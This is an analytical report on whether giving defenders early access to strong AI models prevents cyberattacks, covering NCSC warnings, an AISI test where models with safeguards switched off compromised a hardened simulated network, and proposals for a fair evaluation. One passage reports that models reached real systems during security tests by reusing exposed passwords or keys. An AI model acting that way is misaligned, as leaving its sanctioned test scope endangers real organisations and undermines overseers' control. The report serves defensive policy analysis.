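Attackers may have had easier options. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for the half-year were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and a large share of these were in WordPress plugins. Someone who can get in through an outdated plugin doesn't need a flaw that took the best AI model to find. If attackers did have easier options, Glasswing's fixes prevented few attacks in 2026 but could matter more once those options are gone.

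Too little time may also have passed. By the end of June, Glasswing had run for less than three months, and Daybreak and MDASH for less than two. Among the flaws exploited in the first half of the year, the median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days. VulnCheck added more than two-thirds of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic to its count after its first-half report. Garrity thinks it is too early to judge. He considers the danger overhyped, but expects that giving defenders advanced models will, for now, help them more than it helps attackers.

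### Attacks through familiar weaknesses

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their systems, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its post at length. None of the weaknesses that the attackers used were new. A typical one is a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years and that an agent can find in minutes. The NCSC added that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Giving defenders early access to the attacking model would be a more obvious answer if attackers mainly used flaws that only the best models could find.

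A company can cancel a forgotten key without running an AI attacker, so defending against these attacks required neither the attacker's algorithm nor a close analogue. Lack of access to the attacking tools can't explain why these victims were vulnerable, because the attackers used cheap open models with widely available software such as Artex, which lets a language model carry out an attack from start to finish. The NCSC says such software was originally designed for red teaming.

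However, the NCSC can describe only the attacks that someone noticed. It says that current tools are easy to detect, but warns that later ones may not be. Its sample could miss a careful attacker who exploits an unknown flaw.

### Stronger attackers

A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of much stronger attackers in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built with a security firm and with advice from the NCSC. It follows many recommended practices, such as signing or encrypting internal traffic and reserving a workstation for administrators. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it has no planted way in.

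The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
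| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

In some respects, the network was easier to attack than a well-run company's. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, that one of Windows' main protections was off, and that its software updates dated from before September. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block. But specialists made that mistake while trying to build a network that was hard to attack, and real companies make such mistakes too.

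The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, it cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards. It still advised taking unnecessary systems off the internet, installing patches within hours and watching for intruders, all of which defenders can do without the attacking model.

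The November statement therefore probably holds for attackers with cheap tools and is less certain for attackers with the best models. Good practice would still make their work harder, and a security team might catch them. But AISI could learn how vulnerable its network was only by running a strong attacker. If it had tested the network with GPT-5.6 Sol alone, it would have seen no successful attacks and might have concluded that the network was safe.

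### Disputes over access

An obvious objection to Glasswing is that it favours large firms. Zhuo and colleagues worry most about attacks on small organisations with neglected systems, while Anthropic started with companies whose software much of the world relies on. Anthropic answers that fixing this software also protects everyone who uses it. That is true for users who install the updates, but the updates don't fix flaws in a small firm's own custom-built website.

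Others think that access is the smaller problem. The security experts in Todd's article welcome faster discovery of flaws but think the bottleneck is fixing them. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made a broader argument in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For example, an attacker whose agent crashes a server has lost one target, while a defender whose agent does so may have shut down the business. On this view, a better model is of little use to a hospital that can't take an old system offline long enough to repair it.

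Attackers may also get hold of whatever defenders have. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that restricted models can leak, and Artex shows that criminals can obtain software built for testing. Agents can also cause trouble during tests. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. To limit risks like these, Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to confine offensive agents to audited test ranges and to use what those agents learn to train others that can only defend. Giving more small organisations access would answer the first objection, but it would also create more places from which a model could leak.

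Even without a leak, the head start is short. KBY Technologies cites an AISI estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months. With that lag, open models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and October 2026, before most of the reported open-source flaws had a patch.

### What a fair test would need

Nobody can tell from these counts how many attacks Glasswing prevented. When maintainers patch a flaw and no attack follows, attackers may have been about to find it or may never have found it. Trends over time don't help much. At the start of November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of patches and no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Attackers' tools were changing over the same period, so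 neither the quiet months nor the rise shows whether early access worked.

Comparing Glasswing's partners with other companies would not show whether the programme works either. Many partners have large security teams and would probably have fixed more flaws than other companies even without Mythos Preview. They are also more attractive targets, which could make the programme look less effective than it is.

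A lottery would avoid these problems. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. It could have drawn lots among equally severe flaws to decide which to report first, then compared how often attackers exploited each group. The study would have to be large, because attacks on any given flaw are rare. If attackers exploit 1.3% of flaws and early reporting halves that rate, researchers would need about 3,600 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws in total by November.

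Researchers could learn more from fewer cases by using test attackers. They could give one group of security teams the restricted model and another group a public model, with the same budget and the same network to harden. An attacker that neither group had seen would then try to break into every network. Because such attackers succeed far more often than 1.3% of the time, a few dozen networks might be enough to show a large difference.
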